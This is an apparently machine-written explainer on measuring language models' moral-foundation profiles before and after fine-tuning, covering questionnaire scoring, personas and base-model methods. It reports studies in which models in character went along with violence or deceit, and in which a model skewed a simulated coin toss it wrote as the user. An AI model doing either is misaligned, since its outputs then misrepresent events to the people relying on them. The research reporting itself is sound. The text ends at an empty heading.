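# Measuring the moral values a language model learns from its training text, before and after fine-tuning

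## Moral questionnaires and how language models are trained

Moral questionnaires are surveys in which people rate how much different considerations matter to their judgments of right and wrong. Psychologists wrote them to compare people, especially those with different politics or from different cultures. In the 2020s, researchers began asking large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the same questions. Many of them interpreted the scores as the values a model had learned from its training text. Whether this interpretation is justified depends on what the questionnaires measure in people and on what happens to a model from the start of training until it answers the questions.

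### The five foundations

The best-known of these surveys grew out of Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. They looked for matches between lists of virtues from many cultures and periods and evolutionary accounts of how humans and other primates live together, and settled on five foundations. Care is concern for the suffering and the vulnerable. Fairness covers justice and the honest return of favours. Loyalty includes patriotism, sacrifice for one's group and vigilance against traitors. Authority covers obedience, respect and the duties of those in charge. Sanctity, which many papers call purity, starts with disgust and avoiding contamination and extends to rules about food, sex and worship.

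Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding foundations, because they hold groups together. Human respondents' answers fit this grouping fairly well. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, used a reference sample of 1,282 Norwegians in which care and fairness scores correlated at 0.61 (1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation). The binding foundations correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67, and no individualizing foundation correlated with a binding one above 0.37.

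In this theory, Graham and his co-authors describe the foundations as part of an evolved first draft of the mind, which experience then edits, so a foundation is not yet a value. A language model has no evolved first draft, and researchers can hope to find in it only a trace of the edited versions, as people wrote them down. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, uses a model's "values" or "personality" to mean a systematic pattern in its output and makes no claim about anything behind that pattern.

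### Scoring an answer sheet

The standard instrument is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ), by Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek (2008). It has 30 scored items in two parts, with three items for each foundation in each part. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One loyalty item, in paraphrase, is whether a person betrayed their own group. In the second part, they rate their agreement with a statement, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One authority item, also in paraphrase, is that every child should be taught respect for authority. Two more items, which are unscored, are used to detect people who are not paying attention. One of them offers skill at mathematics as a moral consideration.

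Scoring is plain addition, since a higher answer raises the score on every one of the 30 items. Here is an invented answer sheet:

| Foundation | Relevance answers | Agreement answers | Sum (0–30) | Mean (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 2 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Fairness | 4, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 21 | 3.5 |
| Loyalty | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Authority | 3, 2, 3 | 4, 2, 1 | 15 | 2.5 |
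| Sanctity | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 9 | 1.5 |

The five means make up the respondent's moral profile. To get a single number, researchers average care and fairness into an individualizing score, here 3.75, average the other three foundations into a binding score, here 2.0, and subtract the second from the first, which gives 1.75. The MFQ scoring sheet gives average sums for politically moderate Americans (20.2, 20.5, 16.0, 16.5 and 12.6, in the order of the table), which work out to a difference of about 0.89. Our invented respondent leans much further toward the individualizing side, as American liberals tend to.

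Means from two papers can differ because the papers number the response scale differently. Andersen and Dichas number the answers from 1 to 6, which adds six points to the average care sum of their Norwegians. That sum is 26.7, or 20.7 without the extra points, compared with 20.2 for American moderates. The numbering does not affect the difference between individualizing and binding means, which is 0.94 for the Norwegians, close to the American figure.

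The scales are also fairly rough. A common check is Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and reflects how closely answers to the items of a scale correlate. Psychologists usually want at least 0.70, but in the Norwegian sample it ranged from 0.62 for care to 0.72 for sanctity. The relevance and agreement parts also don't behave as one test. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 464,229 respondents and found that a statistical model fitted much better once it allowed for the two kinds of item, so people's answers depend partly on how the question is asked.

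### Other instruments

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, developed a successor to the MFQ, the MFQ-2, with data from 25 populations, partly because raw MFQ scores were not comparable between some countries. (WEIRD stands for the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies that supply most of psychology's volunteers.) Their main change was to split fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality covers equal treatment and equal outcomes, and one of its items, paraphrased, is that society would have fewer problems if people had equal incomes. Proportionality is about reward according to merit or contribution, so that people who work harder end up richer. On the original MFQ, a socialist and a believer in free markets could both score high on fairness while holding opposite views of what is fair. Atari and colleagues add that equality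 and proportionality are not opposite ends of one scale, since a person can care about merit and still want less inequality.

The MFQ-2 also has no relevance ratings. All 36 items, six for each of its six foundations, are statements that respondents rate from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). Several concern feelings, such as the pain of watching somebody ignore another person's needs, and are odd statements to have a computer program rate. To compute an individualizing score from the MFQ-2, a researcher must first decide whether to include proportionality, so a difference like the 1.75 above does not carry over between versions.

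The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which date from 2015, each describe in about a sentence somebody who violates one moral foundation, and respondents rate how wrong the act is. The researcher infers from the ratings which principles matter to respondents, rather than asking them directly. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gives examples: a teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway (care), an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty), and a girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders (authority). Kirgis used a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

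Instead of these questionnaires, many studies of language models use the Political Compass Test, a website quiz of 62 statements with four possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The Political Compass, which makes the test, regards the usual left–right line as essentially economic, with Stalin and Gandhi both on the left, and adds a second axis for social questions. My Democracy School's *The Political Compass* (2022) describes the result as a point between −10 and +10 on each axis, with the economic axis running from communism to free-market liberalism and the social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Such a point cannot be converted into a moral profile, because two people may favour the same tax rise, one out of compassion for the poor and the other out of loyalty to the nation, and the test will place them together. Drawing conclusions about a model's moral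 foundations from its position on the compass therefore requires a separate argument.

### Liberals and conservatives

A large part of the MFQ's appeal is that it separates liberals from conservatives, so it seems well suited to testing whether a model learned from liberal or conservative text. Haidt and Graham (2007) argued in *When morality opposes justice* that liberals value virtues based on care and fairness, while conservatives value virtues based on all five foundations. They also claimed that liberals do not recognize many conservative concerns as moral ones.

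Graham and colleagues tested the idea in four ways. They first asked 1,613 visitors to a research website to rate the relevance of 15 considerations. More conservative visitors rated care and fairness lower and the binding foundations higher, even after adjustment for age, gender, education and income. The pattern was similar when 2,212 people in the United States rated their agreement with statements. In that group, being one standard deviation more conservative was associated with scores that were higher by 0.67 standard deviations for loyalty, 0.62 for authority and 0.57 for sanctity, and lower by 0.32 for care and 0.43 for fairness.

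In the third study, volunteers said how much money they would need to do things such as kick a dog or renounce their citizenship. Conservatives wanted more than liberals to violate the binding foundations, as the researchers had predicted. After adjustment for religious attendance and other background, they also wanted very slightly more to violate care and fairness, contrary to the prediction.

For the last study, instead of using surveys, the researchers counted moral words in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons, treating the Unitarians as the liberal church. Contrary to the prediction, loyalty words were more common in the Unitarian text (0.52 percent) than in the Baptist text (0.22 percent). Raters then read the words in context and found that Unitarian preachers used several of them to reject group solidarity. After this was corrected for, all five differences were in the predicted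 direction. Inferring the morals of a large body of text from its vocabulary could lead to the same kind of error.

A harder test came in February 2022. The polling firm YouGov showed 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States pairs of vignettes from a pool of 74 and asked them which act was worse. The researchers who commissioned the poll gave every act a severity score *s*, fitted so that the gap between two scores predicts people's choices. Leaving aside the option of calling a pair about equal, the formula is:

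P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ))

The severity scores come from a Bradley–Terry model. Scores from the left and right correlated at 0.94 in Britain and 0.91 in the United States, and even those of strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States correlated at 0.82. The scores should have differed more if the two sides had deeply different moral intuitions.

In April 2023 YouGov had 2,321 Americans compare MFQ items in the same pairwise format. The correlation between left and right was 0.37, and between the two extremes it was 0.05. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 30 items (the interval around 0.37 runs from −0.02 to 0.68), but both are well below the figures for the vignettes. The pairwise format was the same both times, so it cannot explain the gap. The more likely explanation is that people answer abstract items by theorizing about themselves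 and supplying their own examples. One respondent might read "respect for authority" and think of a rude child, while another thinks of a soldier who refuses an order. This evidence suggests that the earlier surveys overstated how far apart liberals and conservatives are in their moral intuitions.

Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that Graham and colleagues had already called relevance ratings "self-theories" in 2009 and had written that the political differences were "neither binary nor absolute". Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) found that people across the political spectrum exaggerate those differences when they answer the MFQ as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. The vignettes also leave out overt politics by design, which may reduce the political differences they measure. A high correlation across 74 acts is also compatible with different weights. If nearly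 everyone rates cruelty as far worse than a tactless joke about an employer, the correlation will be high even when conservatives rate every disloyal act as slightly worse than liberals do. The vignette data show such shifts, in the predicted direction, for care, loyalty and authority, but not for sanctity, supposedly one of the main political divides.

The reply supports only a much narrower claim than the one made in 2007, that liberals and conservatives describe their own principles differently and the MFQ detects the difference. This may matter little for research on language models, because training text is full of people describing their principles. But a researcher who finds a conservative MFQ profile in a model has found that it describes moral principles as conservatives do, and has yet to show that it would judge a particular case as a conservative would.

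### From raw text to an assistant

Kirgis had models from six companies rate 116 vignettes. On average, the models rated violations of care and fairness as worse than a sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less bad. Kirgis could not say at which point in training the difference arose, because many people shape a model before it is finished.

At bottom a language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is a stretch of text. Its output is a list of probabilities, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Ye and colleagues write it as

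P(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎) = *f*(*x*₍<ₜ₎; θ)

where *x*ₜ is the next token, *x*₍<ₜ₎ is all the text before it, and θ stands for the parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that fix the model's behaviour. To write a sentence, the program picks a token, adds it to the input and runs the function again. It can take the most probable token every time, or draw one at random in line with the probabilities, in which case the same question may get different answers on different runs.

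Pretraining is the first and longest stage, and it sets most of what the parameters encode. Developers feed the model a corpus, a body of text that includes books, articles and a large part of the web. At each position the model outputs probabilities for the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This lowers the sum of −log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎) over the corpus. Nobody has to label anything as true or good. If the words "a good child will always" usually precede "obey" and seldom precede "argue" in a corpus, the model learns to give "obey" the higher probability. Any moral leaning a model takes from its corpus has to enter through these next-token predictions.

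A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining. To learn how a particular kind of text affects a model, researchers can train one from scratch on that text alone, but this is expensive, and a small corpus produces a weak model. More often they use continued pretraining, which means giving an already trained model further next-token training on the text they want to study, such as the newspapers of one political side.

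Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers assemble prompts and the replies they want, then train the model to predict those replies token by token. SFT uses the same method as pretraining, but with far fewer examples, chosen specifically for this training.

Preference optimization usually follows. The model produces two replies to the same prompt, and a human rater or another model picks the better one. In one common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), developers use these choices to train a separate reward model that scores replies. They typically fit it with the same Bradley–Terry formula used for the vignettes, with *s* now standing for the quality of a reply instead of the severity of an act. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for changing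 too much from its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It puts into the formula

*s* = β · log(P_new / P_old)

where P_old is the probability of the reply at the start of this stage, P_new is its probability now, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. Training then makes the rater's verdicts as probable as possible under the formula, which pushes the better reply up relative to the worse one. With either method the raters' taste gets into the model, including their taste in moral advice.

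Suppose a base model and an assistant are both given the line "Is it wrong to break a promise to a friend?" The base model treats the line as the opening of a document and continues it. It might add "Is it wrong to lie to a stranger? Discuss with a partner", because such lines appear in classroom worksheets, or it might continue with a bitter forum post about one particular friend. The assistant would more likely write that breaking a promise is usually wrong, that an emergency can excuse it, and that the friend is owed an explanation. The assistant could still produce the worksheet or the forum post, but post-training has made both very unlikely.

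Most studies of this kind test assistants because, as Ye and colleagues point out, these are the models the public uses. An assistant's moral profile combines what the model learned from the corpus with changes from training on developers' chosen replies and raters' judgments. The score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

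## What it means for a body of text to give a model a moral profile

Researchers often use "the values of a corpus" as shorthand, since text itself cannot value anything. The phrase can mean at least five things. The first two are how often moral words occur in the text and what its writers believed. The other three are properties of a model trained on the text. The model's default profile is the moral profile it produces when given a questionnaire and no instruction about whom to imitate. Its range is the set of profiles it can produce when prompted to play particular characters, such as a pious grandmother or a young revolutionary. Its internal representations are patterns of numbers inside the network that track, for instance, whether a speaker approves of something. These patterns may never show in the model's answers.

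A model's moral score can differ from the values of the people who wrote its training text, because the model is trained only on what they wrote. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes writing as the last step in a process where people with beliefs and desires form an intention to communicate. Three invented corpora show how a score can fail to reflect the writers' values.

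### Sermons, enemies and quotations

The preachers in the first corpus condemn adultery, drunkenness and rebellious sons on nearly every page. Dictionaries of moral words usually list virtues and vices separately for each foundation, and counting only the virtue words for sanctity would make these preachers look indifferent to it. *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) merges the two lists, which would correctly give the sermons a high sanctity score. But a comic novel that treats adultery with approval would get the same score, because a merged count doesn't distinguish approval from condemnation. Graham and colleagues met the same problem in their Unitarian sermons.

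A model trained only on these sermons would probably answer a questionnaire as a preacher would, since praise of drink in this corpus always leads to a rebuke. It would express a narrow range of views. For example, it could start a drunkard's speech, but would tend to make him repent by the end of the paragraph.

Now take equal amounts of text from two hostile camps. Members of one camp would answer 5 to all six loyalty items of the MFQ, and members of the other would answer 0. The authors' average is 15 out of 30, which no author would score. Suppose a model has learned the corpus perfectly and nothing in the items gives away a camp. Its profile then depends on how the researcher collects the answers:

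- If all six items go into one conversation, the first answer becomes part of the input and the rest should follow it. Half the answer sheets will total 30 and half will total 0.
- If each item goes into a fresh conversation, every answer is a separate coin toss. Only 2 of the 64 possible sheets match a camp, and the other 62 are sheets that no author would have filled in.
- If the program always takes the most probable token, a corpus split 51 to 49 will produce the pure profile of the larger camp.

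All three procedures are defensible, and researchers use versions of each.

Andreas tested a toy version of this corpus. He generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 short, unlabeled articles, each by one of three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of propositions, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both, including the contradictions. When the trained model wrote articles, 31 percent fitted the first kind of author, 33 percent fitted the second, and 36 percent fitted only the third. The model had learned to imitate individual authors in roughly the right proportions rather than blend them. Andreas concludes that when a corpus comes from people with incompatible beliefs, we have no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about anything. Real authors do not write lists of propositions, and Andreas grants that real models infer their authors less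 cleanly.

Tweets by American liberals and conservatives are a close real-world example of the two camps. He, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, fine-tuned one model, Llama 2, on 4.7 million tweets from each side, with an instruction in each training example that named the side. Afterwards the model could write as either side about lockdowns or abortion, and it matched the emotional and moral tone of real tweets better than their stances. Because the prompts always named a side, the experiment measured the range of profiles the model could express, but not the default profile that such a mixture produces.

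The last corpus is a liberal magazine that fills most of its pages with quotations from conservatives to mock them. It may look conservative by word count, although its authors are liberals. Pretraining gives a token the same weight inside quotation marks as outside them, so the model is trained on more conservative sentences than liberal ones. It may still reject conservative statements on a questionnaire, because the magazine normally follows such statements with mockery. If prompted to answer as a conservative, the model can draw only on quotations that hostile editors selected, so its answers will probably be caricatures.

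### One model, several profiles

Simmons gave models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families short descriptions of an action and told them to explain, as a liberal or a conservative, why it was moral or why it was immoral. Each of the four main models answered 12,000 prompts, and Simmons counted the moral words in the replies with three dictionaries. Moral Foundations Theory predicts more individualizing words from the liberal prompts and more binding words from the conservative ones. Of 60 combinations of model, dictionary and foundation, 49 matched the prediction, and the differences in the other 11 were all smaller than one point. Simmons called this pattern moral mimicry. Because the prompt fixed the verdict, the study measured the reasons the models gave rather than their judgments.

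Questionnaires give similar results. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that models' default scores on the MFQ were fairly stable and that prompts could move a model to a chosen political profile. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) does the reverse, making models endorse or reject a moral value and then measuring their political position.

*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison with people. The study gave the MFQ's agreement items to four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and pooled the answers. By default, the models scored higher than human liberals and conservatives on all five foundations. When prompted to answer as a liberal, they scored 1.67 points lower on sanctity and 1.59 points lower on authority, on a six-point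 scale. When prompted to answer as a conservative, they changed significantly only on fairness.

The models scored higher than real conservatives on care, fairness and everything else in the comparison, so their scores are not good evidence that they were conservative all along. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suggest that the models may simply tend to agree with statements, which on the MFQ would look like strong conviction about everything.

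They also wrote 28 short biographies, such as one of a struggling hardware store owner in Iowa with Protestant values, and had the models answer as these people. On authority, the liberal characters averaged 1.84 points below the models' default and the conservative characters 0.90 above it, a gap of 2.74 points. The gap between human liberals and conservatives in their comparison data works out to about 0.82, so the same models, with the same parameters, produced two political types more than three times as far apart as the real ones. This is roughly what one would expect from a corpus in which each side often describes the other.

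### A disposition or one role among many

Simmons described two ways to understand a default profile. Studies that give the model no identity treat it as having one coherent set of biases. Other researchers think a model can simulate many identities and that the prompt selects one.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the second view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many kinds of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a default profile describes the Assistant's values, not those of the whole model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) fits this view, since it maps 275 roles in the internal activity of three models and locates the default assistant among them. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, the philosophers Keeling and Street (2026)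 go further and attribute beliefs and desires to a character that emerges between the user and the model, but they allow that a fine-tuned model may have a default character.

People who see a moral profile as a disposition can point out that most users meet the model's default behavior, and that traces of it remain when the model plays someone else. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play characters in 40 stories. At 3,846 decision points, they also gave the models the same choice without the character's personality, leaving only a name, a place and some memories. In about three cases out of four, the model's default action was already one that the personality allowed, so acting in character there was not evidence that the role had changed the model's behavior. In about one case out of six, the default was to hold back where the character would have pressed on.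 Still, when a character called for violence, theft or deceit, five of the six models went along about four times out of five. The study measured how hard a character pushes, which is not a moral foundation, so its result applies to moral profiles only by analogy.

Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability exercise, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The tendency held over 50 variants, so the preference affected text the model wrote as the user, not only as the Assistant.

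I think this is good evidence of a disposition, but not of one learned from the corpus. The base model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave heads and tails about equal chances, and the preference came from post-training. For an assistant, the disposition view and the role view are not far apart, since a role that training has made the default and that affects other roles is a disposition for most practical purposes. For a base model trained on many authors, the role view seems much stronger, and a "default" may reflect little more than which author the questionnaire's wording prompts the model to imitate.

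### What counts as one respondent?

In a survey of people, each person fills in one answer sheet. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a personality study, gave each of 344 items to each of 25 models 30 times, for about 258,000 answers. It is unclear whether to count 25 respondents (one per model) or 750 (one per repetition for each model).

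Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, treats each combination of a model and a political persona as a population and collects 50 MFQ answer sheets from it. But the 50 sheets come from one set of parameters and one prompt, and differ only because the program draws tokens at random. The philosopher Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Münker put each of the 32 items to the models separately, so on Chalmers's view each answer sheet combines the answers of 32 respondents.

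Personas are also a poor substitute for people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 31 models the profiles of 30 real survey respondents and sampled 20 answers per profile to a question about change. In 29 models, the personas differed less from one another than the real people did. On average, the personas' answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with those of the people they were based on. Most models seem to have inferred the answer from one line of the profile, about whether the changes mattered to the person.

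The right unit depends on the claim. If the claim is that one newspaper's text produces more loyalty than another's, the unit is the training run, because a second run on the same text, with a different random starting point, would give a somewhat different model. Let *R* be the number of models trained on a corpus and *n* the number of answer sheets from each. The variance of the corpus's average score is then

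σ²_run / *R* + σ²_draw / (*R* · *n*)

where σ_run is the standard deviation between training runs and σ_draw the standard deviation between sheets from one model. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.5 points. With one model and 50 sheets, the standard error is 0.31. With one model and a thousand sheets it is still 0.30, whereas five models with ten sheets each bring it down to 0.15. Collecting more sheets from a single model is like asking one pupil the same questions all afternoon to learn about the school.

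Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is easier because both versions share a pretraining run, so chance differences between pretraining runs can't explain differences between them. But fine-tuning also involves chance, so a claim about what a fine-tuning method does in general still needs several fine-tuned copies.

### The argument in seven premises

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues write that, because their default prompt is neutral, any consistent pattern in the answers can be taken to reflect "ideologies" that the model internalized from its training data. This is the usual interpretation. Drawing it from the answers and using it to make comparisons before and after fine-tuning requires seven premises.

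1. **The answers can be scored at both stages.** A base model has to produce usable ratings, as an assistant does. If it does not, there is no "before" to compare with the "after", and a researcher may mistake a new ability to fill in forms for a change in values.

2. **The scores reflect what the items say.** Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, identify this as a standard assumption of such tests. If a model favours one end of the scale or one option label whatever the statement, its profile records that habit, and two models may differ only in their habits.

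3. **The items mean the same to the models compared.** A model trained on regimental histories may connect betrayal with desertion, and one trained on celebrity news may connect it with affairs. If so, equal scores can hide different values, and unequal scores can come from the same ones.

4. **The scores hold across reasonable prompts.** If a new wording or a randomly chosen persona moves the profile as much as a change of corpus does, the profile belongs to the prompt as much as to the model.

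5. **The scores bear on conduct.** Without this, a profile may still describe how a model talks about moral principles, but nobody can use it to predict the model's advice or its actions.

6. **The differences come from the training text.** Two models often differ in size, developer and post-training as well as in corpus. If one of these produced the gap, the scores may be perfectly sound and the conclusion about the text still wrong.

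7. **Values found after fine-tuning can be traced to pretraining.** If post-training put them there, an assistant's profile tells us about its developers and raters. Comparisons between base models would survive this failure.

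## Getting scorable answers from a model before fine-tuning

A base model may continue a questionnaire with another statement or a heading instead of a rating, while an assistant nearly always gives a rating or declines to. Researchers have therefore often measured the two kinds of model differently, which makes it hard to tell whether their results differ because the values changed or because the method did.

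Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) compared models' moral judgments with two international surveys in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*. They scored GPT-2 and other open models by the probabilities of moral words. OpenAI's interface did not give them those probabilities for GPT-4o, so they asked it for a number between −1 (always wrong) and 1 (always justifiable). Recent fine-tuned models agreed with the surveys much better than many older models did, but Mohammadi and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores from the two methods.

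### Four ways to get a rating

This example uses invented probabilities and an invented loyalty item in the style of the MFQ's agreement part: "A good citizen stands by the country in hard times."

The usual approach does not let the model write anything. As Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe it in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, the researcher prints the question and its labelled options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads off the probability of each label as the next token. The researcher then renormalizes, which means dividing each of these probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. For ratings *k* from 0 to 5, the expected rating is

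score = Σ *k* · P(*k*) / Σ P(*k*)

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compute expected ratings on the MFQ-2 from the model's outputs in this way, for seven base models and their seven fine-tuned versions. Applied to our item, the formula might give this:

| Next token | Base model | Assistant | Either model, renormalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.083 |
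| 1 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.32 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.167 |
| Anything else | 0.988 | 0.04 | dropped |

The assistant and the base model both score 3.08, although the assistant gave the six ratings 96 percent of its probability and the base model gave them 1.2 percent. Dividing by the total probability of the six ratings removes this difference. The score is still a valid measure of which rating is likely if the model gives one at all. But when ratings are this improbable, common patterns in text, such as how often a "4" follows a colon, may affect the score more than the statement does. Reporting the sum Σ P(*k*) next to the score would let readers see the problem.

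A researcher can also leave a blank in a sentence and compare the words that might fill it. This suits models such as BERT, which learn by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. Feng and colleagues placed such models on the Political Compass in 2023. The blank has to come at the end for a model that predicts the next token. Mohammadi and colleagues used sentences of the form "In [country], [topic] is [judgment]", filled the last slot with opposed terms such as "ethical" and "unethical", and averaged the difference in log probability over five pairs.

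Our item could become "Standing by your country in hard times is ___". Suppose "right" has a probability of 0.020 and "wrong" 0.004. The difference of their logarithms is 1.61, because "right" is five times as likely. This difference doesn't reflect that the two words together have only 2.4 percent of the probability, and it has no obvious place on a scale from 0 to 5. Mohammadi and colleagues rescale each model's differences so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest 1. A model that barely distinguishes between topics then gets the same range of scores as one that distinguishes sharply.

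One way to get scorable answers is to let the model write freely and then classify the text, which seems closer to an interview. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) put each test statement and its permitted answers between randomly chosen opening and closing phrases, such as "I select the answer:". The model then wrote up to 100 tokens, and GPT-3.5 matched the text to one of the permitted answers or marked it invalid. Rozado retried invalid responses up to ten times.

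Suppose our base model's reply supports the loyalty statement with probability 0.30, is neutral with probability 0.10, opposes it with probability 0.18, and takes no stance with probability 0.42. If support counts as 5, neutral as 2.5 and opposition as 0, the average over usable replies is 3.02. Retrying until a usable reply arrives is equivalent to renormalizing, since the accepted replies follow the original distribution with the failures removed. With a failure rate of 42 percent, ten independent attempts would all fail on only about two items in 10,000, so the finished answer sheet would look complete.

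The remaining procedure is to show the model some answered questions first. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) developed a version of it in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*. Their prompt listed 60 political questions with the yes-or-no answers of one member of the Swiss parliament, followed by a statement for the model to answer as the next entry. They repeated this with the answers of up to 192 members, averaged the renormalized probability of "yes", and then subtracted the share of members who had actually said yes.

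For our item, the examples would be other MFQ statements with one person's ratings. They might raise the total probability of the six ratings from 0.012 to 0.97, which would solve the problem in the table. But the expected rating would depend on whose answers we used. It might be 3.4 after a patriot's answers and 1.8 after those of someone indifferent to the nation. Haller and colleagues therefore average over many respondents, and their score describes how far a model departs from a population rather than the model's own profile.

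### Where the procedures break down

Haller and colleagues usually could not find "yes" or "no" among a base model's ten most probable tokens unless the prompt included worked answers. Adding these answers let them compare Llama 3.1 models before and after fine-tuning on the same prompt. For the statement that a child does best with one parent at home full-time, the 70-billion-parameter base model overestimated agreement by 21 percentage points, and the fine-tuned version underestimated it by 26.5. The first premise requires this kind of comparison, although the statements concern political attitudes, not moral foundations.

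The same prompt failed with the base version of OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model predicted "no" in all 1,222 cases, which covered seven statements and the politicians who had taken a side on them. Fine-tuning changed only 66 of these to "yes". Interpreted as political views, the base model's answers would be a rejection of both the redistribution of wealth and the idea that everyone benefits from a free market. The uniform "no" disappeared when Haller and colleagues shortened the list of examples, so it depended on the length of the prompt rather than on a fixed attitude of the model.

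OLMo's base model also had the most stable scores in the study, varying by only 1.9 points on average when Haller and colleagues reworded the statements, though a model that ignores the question will also be very consistent. When they replaced the politicians' answers with random ones, the variation in the smaller Llama base model's scores rose only from 4.6 to 5.2 points. The worked answers seem to have taught the models mainly what an answer looks like. Random answers could still change the scores, and in some cases reversed their direction.

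Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, decided not to score base models. Before their main experiment, in which they fine-tuned models on different mixtures of opinions, they gave three base models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and took the option number with the highest score as the answer. Each model chose the first option on at least 94.9 percent of the questions in every set. In an appendix, they explain that these models had not been trained to answer in the required format, so the outputs "cannot be interpreted as value preferences". If they had reported only an average position, readers could easily have mistaken it for an opinion.

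Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had more success with three pairs of base and fine-tuned models. They asked each model to support or oppose the policies in a large American election survey. They repeated each item ten times, reversing the order of the options in half the trials, and kept the most frequent answer. They had to exclude a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always picked the first option.

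On a left–right scale fitted to voters' answers, the remaining base models were mostly near the centre, and all three fine-tuned versions were close to strong Democrats. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduced or greatly amplified the partisan lean. "Amplified" seems more accurate for Llama 3.1 70B, because its base version was already between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 survey.

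They also measured inconsistency. Each conservative answer counted as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and the variance of a model's answers was its score, with a maximum of 1 for an even split:

| Respondent | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The median voter scores 0.79 for inconsistency, and strong partisans average 0.61. Before fine-tuning, Llama was about as inconsistent as an ordinary voter, while Falcon and Qwen were almost as inconsistent as the measure allows. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's positions more coherent.

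The measure can't support so strong a conclusion, because it depends only on the mean answer. When every answer is +1 or −1 and their mean is *m*, the variance is 1 − *m*². Llama's base version gave 26 percent conservative answers, so *m* is −0.48 and the variance is 0.77. Any move away from an even split lowers the variance, so the fall in inconsistency is largely the leftward shift counted a second time. Tossing a coin for each of the survey's 46 items would give a variance of 0.98 on average, and the variance alone can't distinguish Falcon's or Qwen's answers from coin tosses.

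Other evidence suggests that the two models were not answering at random. Their most frequent answers agreed across the two option orders more than 85 percent of the time, whereas random answers would agree about half the time. This check rules out a habit of picking the first option, but not a habit of choosing "Support". If a survey contains proposals from both sides, a model that supports everything will also score near the centre.

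### Moderate values or no position

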